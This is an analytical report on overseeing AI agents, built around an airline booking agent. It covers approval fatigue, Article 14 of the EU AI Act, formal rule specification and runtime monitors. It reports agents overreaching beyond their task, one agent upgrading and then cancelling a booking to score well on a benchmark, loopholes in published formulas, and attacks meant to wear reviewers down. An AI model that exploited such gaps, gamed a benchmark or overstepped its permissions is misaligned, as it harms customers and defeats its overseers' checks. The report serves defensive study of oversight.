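Better records of an agent's actions also mean more surveillance of its users. A shopping agent's trace can reveal its user's health, finances, travel and friends, often in the user's own words. Booth and colleagues want systems to track users' prompts and the sources of an agent's data, which would help investigators reconstruct a prompt injection attack. This tracking would also create a detailed record of users' lives that employers, hackers and governments might want to read.

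Good design can reduce the conflict. AP2 lets the agent show each company only the conditions that company needs to check, so the airline need not learn what else the traveller has authorised. The agent also never handles her card details. The World Economic Forum's passport would carry an agent's permissions but keep personal data in separate registries. These measures limit what merchants learn about the traveller, but whoever runs the registry or issues the credentials may still be able to connect all her purchases.

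Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent should have a permanent identifier or a new one for each task. With a permanent identifier, merchants can recognise an agent that has cheated before, but they can also combine their records to build a profile of its user. A new identifier for each task prevents this profiling, and the issuer could keep the link to the user and reveal it only when the law requires. Changing the identifier for each task seems the better default for ordinary purchases. The issuer would need close supervision, because it would hold the only complete record.

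The identification required of an agent should also depend on what it does. An airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket, but a news site does not need to know who asked an agent to read an article. The site can reasonably expect to know that its visitor is an agent and how to reach the company responsible if something goes wrong. Sites could misuse that knowledge, for instance by blocking agents that compare prices, so developers have commercial as well as privacy reasons for hiding their agents. Neither justifies hiding an agent that can spend money or change someone else's records.

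## Can human supervisors keep up with agents?

A stop button and a complete log help only if somebody uses them in time. People cannot check every action a busy agent takes, and evidence from 2026 suggests that many stop reading approval requests carefully well before there are too many to read. They supervise better when they receive only a few important requests, have enough time to read them and have the authority to refuse.

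### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Form | Example with the airline's booking agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | An employee confirms each tool call | Too many requests to read properly |
| Approve only high-risk actions | An employee confirms refunds above £200 | The rule that sorts the actions may misjudge the risk |
| Watch and interrupt | An employee follows the agent live and can stop it | The harm may come before the employee reacts |
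| Review afterwards | An employee reads a sample of yesterday's traces | The money or data may already be gone |

How much autonomy an agent gets doesn't have to depend on how capable the model is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, so an airline with an excellent agent could still require approval for every refund. Reviewers can also do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who may change the details of an action or add context before it runs.

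Many people combine methods of supervising agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

Supervising an automated system is hard. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after driving itself for just under 20 minutes. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. People supervising AI agents face a similar problem, because a long stretch of routine work can end in one quick, harmful tool call.

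### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants, but not the booking agent. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

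Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its supervisors to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure

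For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that deployers of agents should still be able to show a recorded decision for every consequential action. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data could steal a customer file through three calls that each look harmless. One commenter replied that the deployer should first explain why it gave the agent all three permissions, and that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara promotes a tool that produces such records, but he has a point that explaining the permissions can't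 show how the agent used them.

The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a mismatch: the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where motivation and organisation also affect it. For example, an employer that gives a recruiter 400 applications a day can make even the provider's best-designed warning ineffective. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving bias may require knowing what an unbiased supervisor would have decided.

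### How people behave

Research on automated advice gives little reason to expect human checks to catch most mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such checks. He found that the vast majority of research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions.

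A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the same conclusion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with either fair or discriminatory advice from an AI system. They report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Human review therefore did not stop the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission (2025).

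Agents differ from these systems because they ask permission to act. The best data on how people respond comes from programming, where agents spread first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission requests. This may be because most requests are harmless, but other studies suggest that many users barely read them.

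Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People probably understate such habits. One interviewee said that reviewing every request "defeats the point of being faster", because he had to click something every ten seconds.

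In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Their code review could miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The sample is not representative, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

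Many users eventually switch approval off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

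That explanation is plausible but generous. The Decoder interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The company that sells the agent supplied the data and used its own model to classify it.

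Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether careful approval would work in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
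- People who saw only the ten actions that a model had selected blocked 53.9%. The selection included all seven cases of overreach.
- People who set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") blocked about 40%.

The standing rules did badly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Even without this comparison, the first group's result is worrying, because people with only 18 decisions to make and no real work to distract them still let through four in ten of the actions they should have stopped.

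*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that real users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the consequences in its analysis of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

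### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose the airline's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and a person needs one minute to review each. A reviewer who works seven hours without a break can check 420 calls. The airline would therefore need 120 reviewers every day, and few companies would buy agents that required that many.

If software sends only 1% of the calls for review, 500 remain. Reviewing them takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, slightly more than one person's working day, so two reviewers could handle them and have time to think. The other 49,500 calls go ahead without human review, so safety depends on how well the software chooses which calls to send.

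If 50 of the day's calls are dangerous, the sorting rule has to catch nearly all of them, and it has to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the harmless calls to stay within 500 reviews. Automated monitors can check every call without tiring, but the one Anthropic built for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

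At 17%, eight or nine dangerous calls would skip review. If the reviewers then approved 40% of the dangerous calls they saw, as Yan's first group did, another 17 or so would get through, so about half of the 50 would take effect. If the airline hired all 120 reviewers and they were no more attentive, 20 dangerous calls would still get through. The 118 extra reviewers might therefore prevent only about five more dangerous calls a day. These totals are only an illustration, because the rates come from very different settings.

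*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. The study had no human participants, so it shows that this can happen under reasonable assumptions, not how often it does. Attackers might exploit the same weakness. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

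The rule must also consider calls in combination, or it will miss split refunds and thefts like the one Sirkkavaara describes.

### What would help

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* recommends automating low-risk decisions and keeping human validation for high-risk ones. One way to sort actions is by whether anyone can reverse them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, 400 of the airline's 50,000 would be. But Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and a booking agent may send one after almost every job. The airline would therefore also have to consider how much harm an action could do, so that it lets routine confirmations through but holds large refunds and any message containing passport details for review.

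Delaying some irreversible actions can give people time to stop them. If the airline held large refunds for an hour, a reviewer could cancel one before the money left. The delay has to be longer than the time people take to react, which was five and a half hours at OpenAI in July. It also makes honest customers wait, and it doesn't suit urgent tasks such as rebooking a passenger whose flight leaves in 40 minutes.

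Rehearsals would show whether supervision works. The airline could put fake improper refunds in the queue and record how many its reviewers caught, much as Yan did. It could also time how long staff take to stop the agent and revoke its credentials. The Parliament Magazine published a call for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. Rehearsals should include days with few bad requests. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's test were overreach, but real reviewers might see one bad request in hundreds and could more easily miss it.

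Competence requirements are worth having but easy to overrate. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people check. A specific habit may help more, since developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Training should therefore teach particular checks, and requests for approval should state what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

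Anthropic opposes laws that would make people approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits commercially from less friction, and Yan's results show that approval does stop some overreach. But the argument is sound at 50,000 calls a day. A more useful law could require deployers to show through rehearsals that their supervisors catch most serious errors and can stop the agent in time.

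### Who takes the blame?

A human supervisor can also serve as someone to blame. Green argues that oversight rules let vendors and agencies push responsibility onto low-level staff while the faulty system stays in use. An airline employee who approved one bad refund among the day's 420 requests would be easy to blame, although she chose neither the agent nor the workload.

The usual reply is that nobody enforces a duty unless it is assigned to someone in particular. The warnings OpenAI missed in June support this, because a named person with a clear duty to act on them might have stopped the tests.

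The objection is strongest when the named person is responsible for the agent but has no power over it. The airline should therefore name a manager who sets the agent's permissions, decides how many requests each reviewer handles and can shut the agent down. Green would go further and make the institution answerable. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. A private airline has no such public process, but it could give the same kind of evidence to an auditor or regulator before deploying the agent.

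## How can a behavioural rule be written so that a machine can check it?

An airline that wants to prove its booking agent behaves properly needs specifications, which are rules precise enough that the agent's trace, the record of what it did, either satisfies or breaks each one. Engineers can write specifications fairly easily for tool calls, such as a limit on refunds. They have no comparable method for "do not mislead the customer". If they make a mistake in translating a rule from English, the airline can end up proving that its agent followed the wrong rule.

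### Four rules for the booking agent

Suppose the airline's policy has four rules. The agent may issue refunds, must not refund more than the fare, must look up a reservation before cancelling it, and must not send passenger data to outside addresses.

"May issue refunds" is a permission, and no agent can break a permission on its own. It becomes checkable once the airline adds that the agent may do nothing without permission. Access policies work this way. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, the rule could read:

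`permit(principal == Agent::"booking", action == Action::"refund", resource);`

The principal is whoever makes the request, and a rule that leaves the resource open covers every reservation. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the agent could not issue travel vouchers until someone wrote a rule allowing it.

The rule about cancelling concerns the order of two actions, so it needs a way to refer to both. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, a system that checks agents' plans and actions, use first-order logic, which can pick out individual tool calls and compare their contents. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

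∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*c*′ : Lookup. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.id = *c*.id

- ∀*c* : Cancel means "for every call *c* to the cancellation tool".
- ∃*c*′ : Lookup means "there is a call *c*′ to the lookup tool".
- *c*′ ≺ *c* means that *c*′ happened before *c*.
- ∧ means "and".
- *c*′.id = *c*.id means that both calls name the same reservation.

If the agent looks up reservation A and then cancels A, the trace satisfies the formula. If it looks up A and cancels B, or cancels A and looks it up afterwards, the trace violates the formula. A trace with no cancellations also satisfies the formula, because there is no *c* to test.

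An agent could satisfy the formula by looking up a reservation and ignoring the result. The airline's policy forbids cancelling a trip that the passenger has already begun, so He and colleagues also require an earlier call to a tool that checks whether the trip has begun. They add the condition *c*′.*r* = true, where *r* is the tool's result.

The limit on refunds uses the same pattern with a comparison of amounts:

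∀*c* : Refund. ∃*c*′ : Lookup. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.id = *c*.id ∧ *c*.amount ≤ *c*′.*r*.fare

Repeated refunds could together exceed this limit, so the rule should compare the fare with the total of all refunds on that reservation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses counters that add up such quantities during a session. A counter that restarts with each session would leave out refunds from earlier sessions, so the airline would do better to take the total from its database.

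Another rule from He and colleagues requires the refund to derive from the reservation. It is written *c*′.*r* ⇝ *c*.amount, where ⇝ means that data from the lookup contributed to the amount. This prevents the agent from inventing a figure, but it would still allow a refund of twice the fare, because that amount also derives from the fare. The airline therefore needs the limit as well.

The same symbol can express the rule on passenger data:

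∀*c* : Email. outside(*c*.to) ⇒ ¬∃*c*′ : Lookup. *c*′.*r* ⇝ *c*.body

Here ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The rule means that if an email goes to an outside address, no lookup may have contributed to its text. The airline first has to define "outside", since a passenger's own email address is outside the airline. It is harder to check whether a lookup contributed to the text. In an ordinary program, software can track a value from one variable to the next, but when a language model reads the passenger's details and writes new text, nobody can reliably tell which parts depend on those details.

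A cautious checker could treat everything the model writes after a lookup as passenger data, but this would block many harmless emails. The airline could instead allow emails only to its own staff and to the address on the reservation. That rule is easy to check, though it would stop the agent from emailing a hotel about a late arrival.

### The languages in use

| Language | What a rule expresses | Example |
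|---|---|---|
| Access policy, such as Cedar | Who may do what to which resource | The agent may issue refunds |
| Event rule, such as AgentSpec | What to do when an event occurs and a condition holds | If a refund exceeds £200, block it |
| Temporal logic | What must always hold or eventually happen | A receipt follows every refund |
| Tool contract | What must hold before and after a call | Before: the amount is positive. After: the tool returns a confirmation number |

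Access policies are the easiest to read, but they keep no record of earlier requests. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that the policy language Cedar evaluates each request independently, which makes rules about order hard to express. To enforce such rules, other software would have to record the agent's history and supply it with each request.

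AgentSpec's rules combine a trigger, a condition and a response. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, object that such rules cannot refer to data held inside the tools, such as the payment method on an order. Their own system, Agent-C, can query that data. It also offers ready-made patterns for people who would rather not write logic. The rule on cancelling would become:

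`Before(cancel(id = x), True, lookup(id = y), x == y)`

"True" means the rule applies to every cancellation, and the last part requires the two reservation numbers to match. Agent-C translates the pattern into first-order logic.

Temporal logic adds operators for time, including G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). G(refund → F receipt) means that a receipt must eventually follow every refund. A checker has to treat this obligation differently from a prohibition. A forbidden refund breaks a prohibition immediately, but a missing receipt may still arrive, so the checker can confirm that the obligation was breached only when the session ends. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a version of the logic designed for traces that end.

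Xiao and colleagues also write contracts for the agent as a whole, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption may be that the airline's policy service supplies valid information about refund limits, and the guarantee may be that the agent stays within them. This helps an auditor tell a fault in the agent from a fault elsewhere. But if the assumption fails, the contract no longer binds the agent, so the airline must make someone responsible for the policy service too.

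### What resists this treatment

An agent can mislead a customer without making a tool call, for example by telling her that most people choose a voucher when she is entitled to cash. The statement may even be true. Mondl et al. acknowledge that their policies can block tool calls but can't control what an agent says. He et al. likewise checked their formulas only against policy clauses that govern changes to records and are observable in a tool-call trace.

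Engineers can sometimes turn part of a conversation into a tool call. An airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records this confirmation. A formula can then require a call to that tool before each cancellation. Because the agent makes the call, satisfying the formula shows only that the agent recorded an approval. A button pressed by the customer would be better evidence that she approved the change.

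"Avoid harm" has a similar problem, because a checker needs a list of harms. The airline can substitute specific rules, such as a ban on cancelling within 24 hours of departure without an employee's approval. An agent could follow all of them and still strand a passenger by booking a connection she cannot make.

Exceptions are easier to write but create loopholes. The cancellation formula of He and colleagues accepts any of four grounds: the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. In one test without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, then cancelled it, and received full marks on the benchmark. He and colleagues count the upgrade as a violation, but their printed formula would allow the cancellation if the agent, after upgrading the ticket, looked it up again and confirmed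 that the passenger had not yet flown. The airline could forbid cancellation after an upgrade in the same session, but an agent could then wait for the next session.

Duties can also conflict. The ban on sending passenger data outside the airline would conflict with a law requiring the airline to send passenger lists to border authorities. Mondl and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues use software that can detect some contradictions between rules. The software cannot decide which duty should take priority, so the airline has to decide in advance and write an exception.

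Compliance with some rules is better judged by a person or a language model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found that strict enforcement helped when a rule depended on recorded facts, such as whether a step was complete, but could do harm when the rule depended on interpreting free text.

### Rules in ordinary language

The companies that train models also write rules for them, mostly in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override those of a business using the model, which override the user's. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that businesses or users may change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explaining the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Claude is meant to weigh competing considerations, and the constitution prohibits only a short list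 of extreme cases outright.

This approach suits honesty and the avoidance of harm, because a model can apply a reason to a situation that nobody foresaw. But it makes compliance much harder to audit. Two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was misleading, and even an absolute ban on serious help with weapons requires someone to judge what counts as serious.

Models also break much plainer written rules. Kamath and colleagues gave agents the written policies of an online shop and an airline but did not enforce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the whole policy in 93% of ordinary shop tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks. When simulated customers tried to get it to break the shop's rules, it followed the whole policy in only 4 of 17 cases. In a later test by He and colleagues, four models followed the airline policy in 58% to 82% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing best.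 Newer models may do better. These experiments tested business policies, so they don't show how closely the models follow the Model Spec or the constitution. The researchers could count breaches consistently only because they had first turned the policies into formulas.

### Translating a policy with a language model

Writing formulas by hand takes expertise, so researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. The accuracy of the results varies widely.

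| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| English into a planning language, on one benchmark | 24.8–34.2% had the right meaning |
| Mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs | 87.2% passed Lean's check, 57.7% had the right meaning |
| English statements about how a program should behave | 75.7% or 89.7% correct, depending on the model |

The lowest figures come from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies. It gives most of the field's main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. None of the three tasks involved translating a company's policy for its agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to how good the airline's translation would be.

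The Lean result, from *Beyond Compilation* (2026), matters because a formula that passes an automatic grammar check can easily be mistaken for a correct translation. For the system in the table, almost 30% of all translations passed the check but failed the test of meaning. For another of the eight systems tested, the gap between the two pass rates was only 1.3 percentage points, and some evidence suggests that newer models make fewer real translation errors.

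*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common mistakes, including reversed conditions. Suppose the airline's rule is "if the agent issues a large refund, an employee has approved it". The reversed version is "if an employee has approved a large refund, the agent issues it". Both are valid formulas and use the same words, but the second allows any number of unapproved large refunds.

When translating a policy, a model may also correct it instead of preserving its meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), the source of the figures on programs, found that translations were less accurate when the English statement was itself wrong, and suggests that models are biased towards specifications that look valid. If the airline had an unusual refund rule, a model might replace it with a more common one.

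People make such mistakes too. The shop policy that Kamath and colleagues used allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. They call their formula "a faithful formal translation", but it accepts any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks this, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still satisfy the formula.

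The airline rules in He and colleagues' paper contain a similar gap. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula as printed accepts either amount in either case. Three passengers on a delayed flight should receive $150, yet an agent that paid them $300 would pass. A checker that enforced this formula perfectly would still allow the overpayment, and an auditor who saw only a record of 100% compliance would have no reason to look further.

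### Checking the translation

One way to find errors in a formula is to translate it back into English, turn that English into a second formula, and have software test whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas laws on transport, parks and wildlife. Rules that failed the test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed. The method is useful for deciding which formulas a person should read first. It can miss an error that appears in both formulas, such as a word that the model mistranslates the same way each time.

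Mondl and colleagues use two automatic critics. Ordinary software checks for bad syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a language model then compares the meaning with the original policy. They tested the method on 88 rules for agents that handle medical records, of which earlier researchers had coded only 23 by hand. The new policies covered more of the 88 rules, but it isn't clear how well. They blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a record, but a policy that banned every change would have blocked 100%. Mondl and colleagues did not test whether agents could still do their jobs. All three researchers work for Sondera, which released the software.

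Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop policy. An agent using those rules complied in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as with handwritten rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones, though, and tended to include unnecessary checks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one agent model on one set of ordinary tasks, and those tasks may not have included any situations where the differences between the rules mattered.

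He and colleagues combined both approaches. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers corrected them by going through the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 formulas for the airline. When the researchers later audited the results, they still found wrong and missing rules. An airline can easily spare a few hours, but it should expect to keep correcting the formulas after the agent goes into use.

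### Who writes the rules, and who may change them?

The person who understands a refund policy best may be unable to read a formula, so the airline's refunds manager should decide what the rule means and an engineer should write it as a formula. Before using it, they could agree on a set of example traces, some that must pass and some that must fail. A trace with a delayed flight and $300 in compensation would have exposed the error above without the manager having to read the formula.

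An agent should not be able to change its own rules. This is harder to ensure when the rules come from the user's instructions. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's own model extracted a project's steps and their required order from the user's brief, and updated them when the user changed the plan. Any mistakes it made went into the rules uncorrected. In ordinary use, the model might also mistake text planted on a web page for a change of plan. A sensible system would let an airline's customers add restrictions, such as "don't change my seat", but never relax the airline's own limits.

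Xiao and colleagues keep their contracts in a library separate from the model, so the airline could replace the model without rewriting its rules. But the airline could also loosen a rule for a busy weekend and restore it before an audit. To prevent this, it should record who approved each version and when, and give a hash of each version to an outside witness, as it could for its logs. The auditor could then test every trace against the version in force at the time. Some changes will be legitimate, since Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch protections off if the rules are too strict.

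The airline has good reason to write rules that protect its money and its customers, but much less reason to write rules that protect a hotel whose website its agent might break into. Rules that protect outsiders like the hotel probably have to come from legislators or regulators, who could also require the airline to show an auditor the formulas it uses to apply them.

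## Which rules can be enforced while an agent runs?

Software outside the model can check each tool call before it takes effect and block any call that would break a rule. Such a monitor can reliably stop a booking agent from refunding more than the fare, because the breach would happen in one identifiable call. It can't make the agent answer a customer, and it can block only calls that pass through it and break a rule somebody has written.

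### One cancellation, call by call

Suppose a passenger asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123, which cost £180. The monitor enforces three rules. Before cancelling, the agent must confirm that she has not yet flown, refunds on a reservation must not total more than the fare, and a receipt must follow every refund.

| Step | Proposed action | Monitor's decision | Monitor's record afterwards |
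|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up RES123 | Allow | Fare £180, refunds £0 |
| 2 | Cancel RES123 | Block: no flight check | Unchanged |
| 3 | Check RES123 for flights already taken | Allow | None taken |
| 4 | Cancel RES123 | Allow | Reservation cancelled |
| 5 | Refund £180 | Allow | Refunds £180, receipt owed |
| 6 | Refund another £20 | Block: total would be £200 | Unchanged |
| 7 | End the session | Remind the agent about the receipt | Unchanged |
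| 8 | Send the receipt | Allow | Nothing owed |

The first four steps follow an example from He and colleagues. At step 2, their monitor provisionally adds the cancellation to the trace, with its result left blank, and tests the rules on the longer trace. It finds no earlier flight check for RES123, so it blocks the call before it reaches the database and tells the model to run the check first. At step 4, the same call passes because the trace now contains the check and its result.

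After a tool runs, the monitor records the result and compares it with a description of what the tool should do. If the cancellation tool returned a reservation that was still active, the monitor would end the session, because its description of the tools would no longer be reliable.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, builds on a result that Fred Schneider published in 2000: a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose every violation shows at a definite moment. Let *P* be the set of traces that follow the rule. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every trace *x* outside *P*, there is a number *n* such that

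*x*₁…*x*ₙ*y* ∉ *P* for every *y*

Here *x*₁…*x*ₙ are the first *n* actions of the trace, and *y* is any continuation of them. The limit on refunds is a safety property because once the agent has refunded £200 on a £180 fare, nothing it does later can make the trace comply.

No finite trace can prove a violation of the rule "every customer is eventually answered", because a late answer may still come. Theorists call this a liveness property. The airline can turn it into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, after which the violation is definite. But a monitor still can't prevent that violation by blocking a tool call, because the violation happens when time runs out.

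A monitor can block an agent's action but can't force one, so systems that enforce rules can only partly ensure that an agent takes a required step. Soteria, built by He and colleagues, checks in advance that every successful route through the agent's plan includes the step. ContrAgent, a contract-based monitor built by Xiao and colleagues, lists unmet duties at the end of a session and asks the agent to carry them out. It can also require a particular action to come next and reject any other. All of these methods still depend on the model to act. An airline that must send a receipt after every refund would do better to have ordinary code send it.

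Monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described edit automata, monitors that can suppress an action and reinsert it later. For example, a rule might require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

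Ray studies a monitor that must decide on each call immediately, because the call's effect may be irreversible. If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Delaying calls is awkward because agents often need the result of one call to choose the next. It can still work for some actions, as when an airline delays large refunds for an hour.

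Ray asks when a monitor can meet two demands at once. It must never let a violation through, and it must never alter a trace that follows the rule. He proves that it can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the monitor's memory is rich enough to tell, after each call, whether the trace so far is still acceptable. (The rule must also be one that at least one trace can satisfy.)

A monitor can enforce a safety property by blocking the call that would make the trace unacceptable. If a rule is not a safety property, some trace breaks it even though every finite beginning of that trace is acceptable. A monitor that never interferes with a compliant trace has to allow every step, and so allows the violation. Letting the monitor replace a call with a safer one doesn't make more rules enforceable, though it may make the agent more useful.

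The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The monitor sees every action before it takes effect.
- It gets correct answers to every factual question in the rules, such as whether an email contains passport details.
- Blocking a call has no outside effect, so the theorem leaves out delays and retries.

Daily limits also need a clock that the agent can't change.

The assumption about correct answers fails whenever a language model has to judge the facts. The monitor then has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked calls, and no threshold removes both. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 written instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a target of missing at most 5% of harmful instructions, his calibration method set every judge to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges because each calibration set contained only 17 or 18 harmful instructions, too few for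 the method to certify 5% even for a perfect judge. With a target of 10%, one model, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

Ray also shows that a program can't always check a set of rules for mistakes. An airline might want to know whether a rule could ever block anything, since a rule that couldn't is probably a mistake. No program can determine this for every set of rules if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero. It can be done in a restricted language where counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed limits. A daily cap on each customer's refunds can be written in that language. The limit based on the fare can't, because it differs between reservations, but a monitor can still enforce it.

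### How well the systems work

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, works while the model is still writing a tool call. It adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the session could still end in compliance. If not, Agent-C makes the model write a different call. With an open-weight model, it can go back to the start of the call, but with a commercial model it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it returns an error to the model.

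In Soteria, the model first writes a plan in a small programming language, and a verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every route through the plan follows the rules. If the proof fails, the model gets a description of the fault and tries again, up to eight times. Soteria then carries out the best plan available while its monitor checks each call, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a perfect plan.

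ContrAgent stores only the part of each rule that has yet to be satisfied. If a rule requires a receipt after a refund, for example, then once the refund is made it stores only that a receipt is still due. The time per check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the trace. The checks don't use a language model, and a typical one on the benchmark SOPBench took about a tenth of a millisecond.

AgentSpec checks each call against its event rules and blocks any that breaks one. Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls agents' privileges through rules that a solver can check. None of the teams whose results appear below tested Progent.

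In this table, the first figure in each pair is for a model that had the rules in its instructions but no monitor, and the second is for the named system.

| System | Test and model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Online shop, Qwen3-32B | 62% → 0% | 26% → 53% | 44% more time |
| AgentSpec | Online shop, Qwen3-32B | 62% → 16% | 26% → 37% | 23% more time |
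| Soteria | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 52% → 88% | $0.80 per task instead of $0.32 |
| AgentSpec | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% → 14% | 52% → 56% | $0.34 per task instead of $0.32 |
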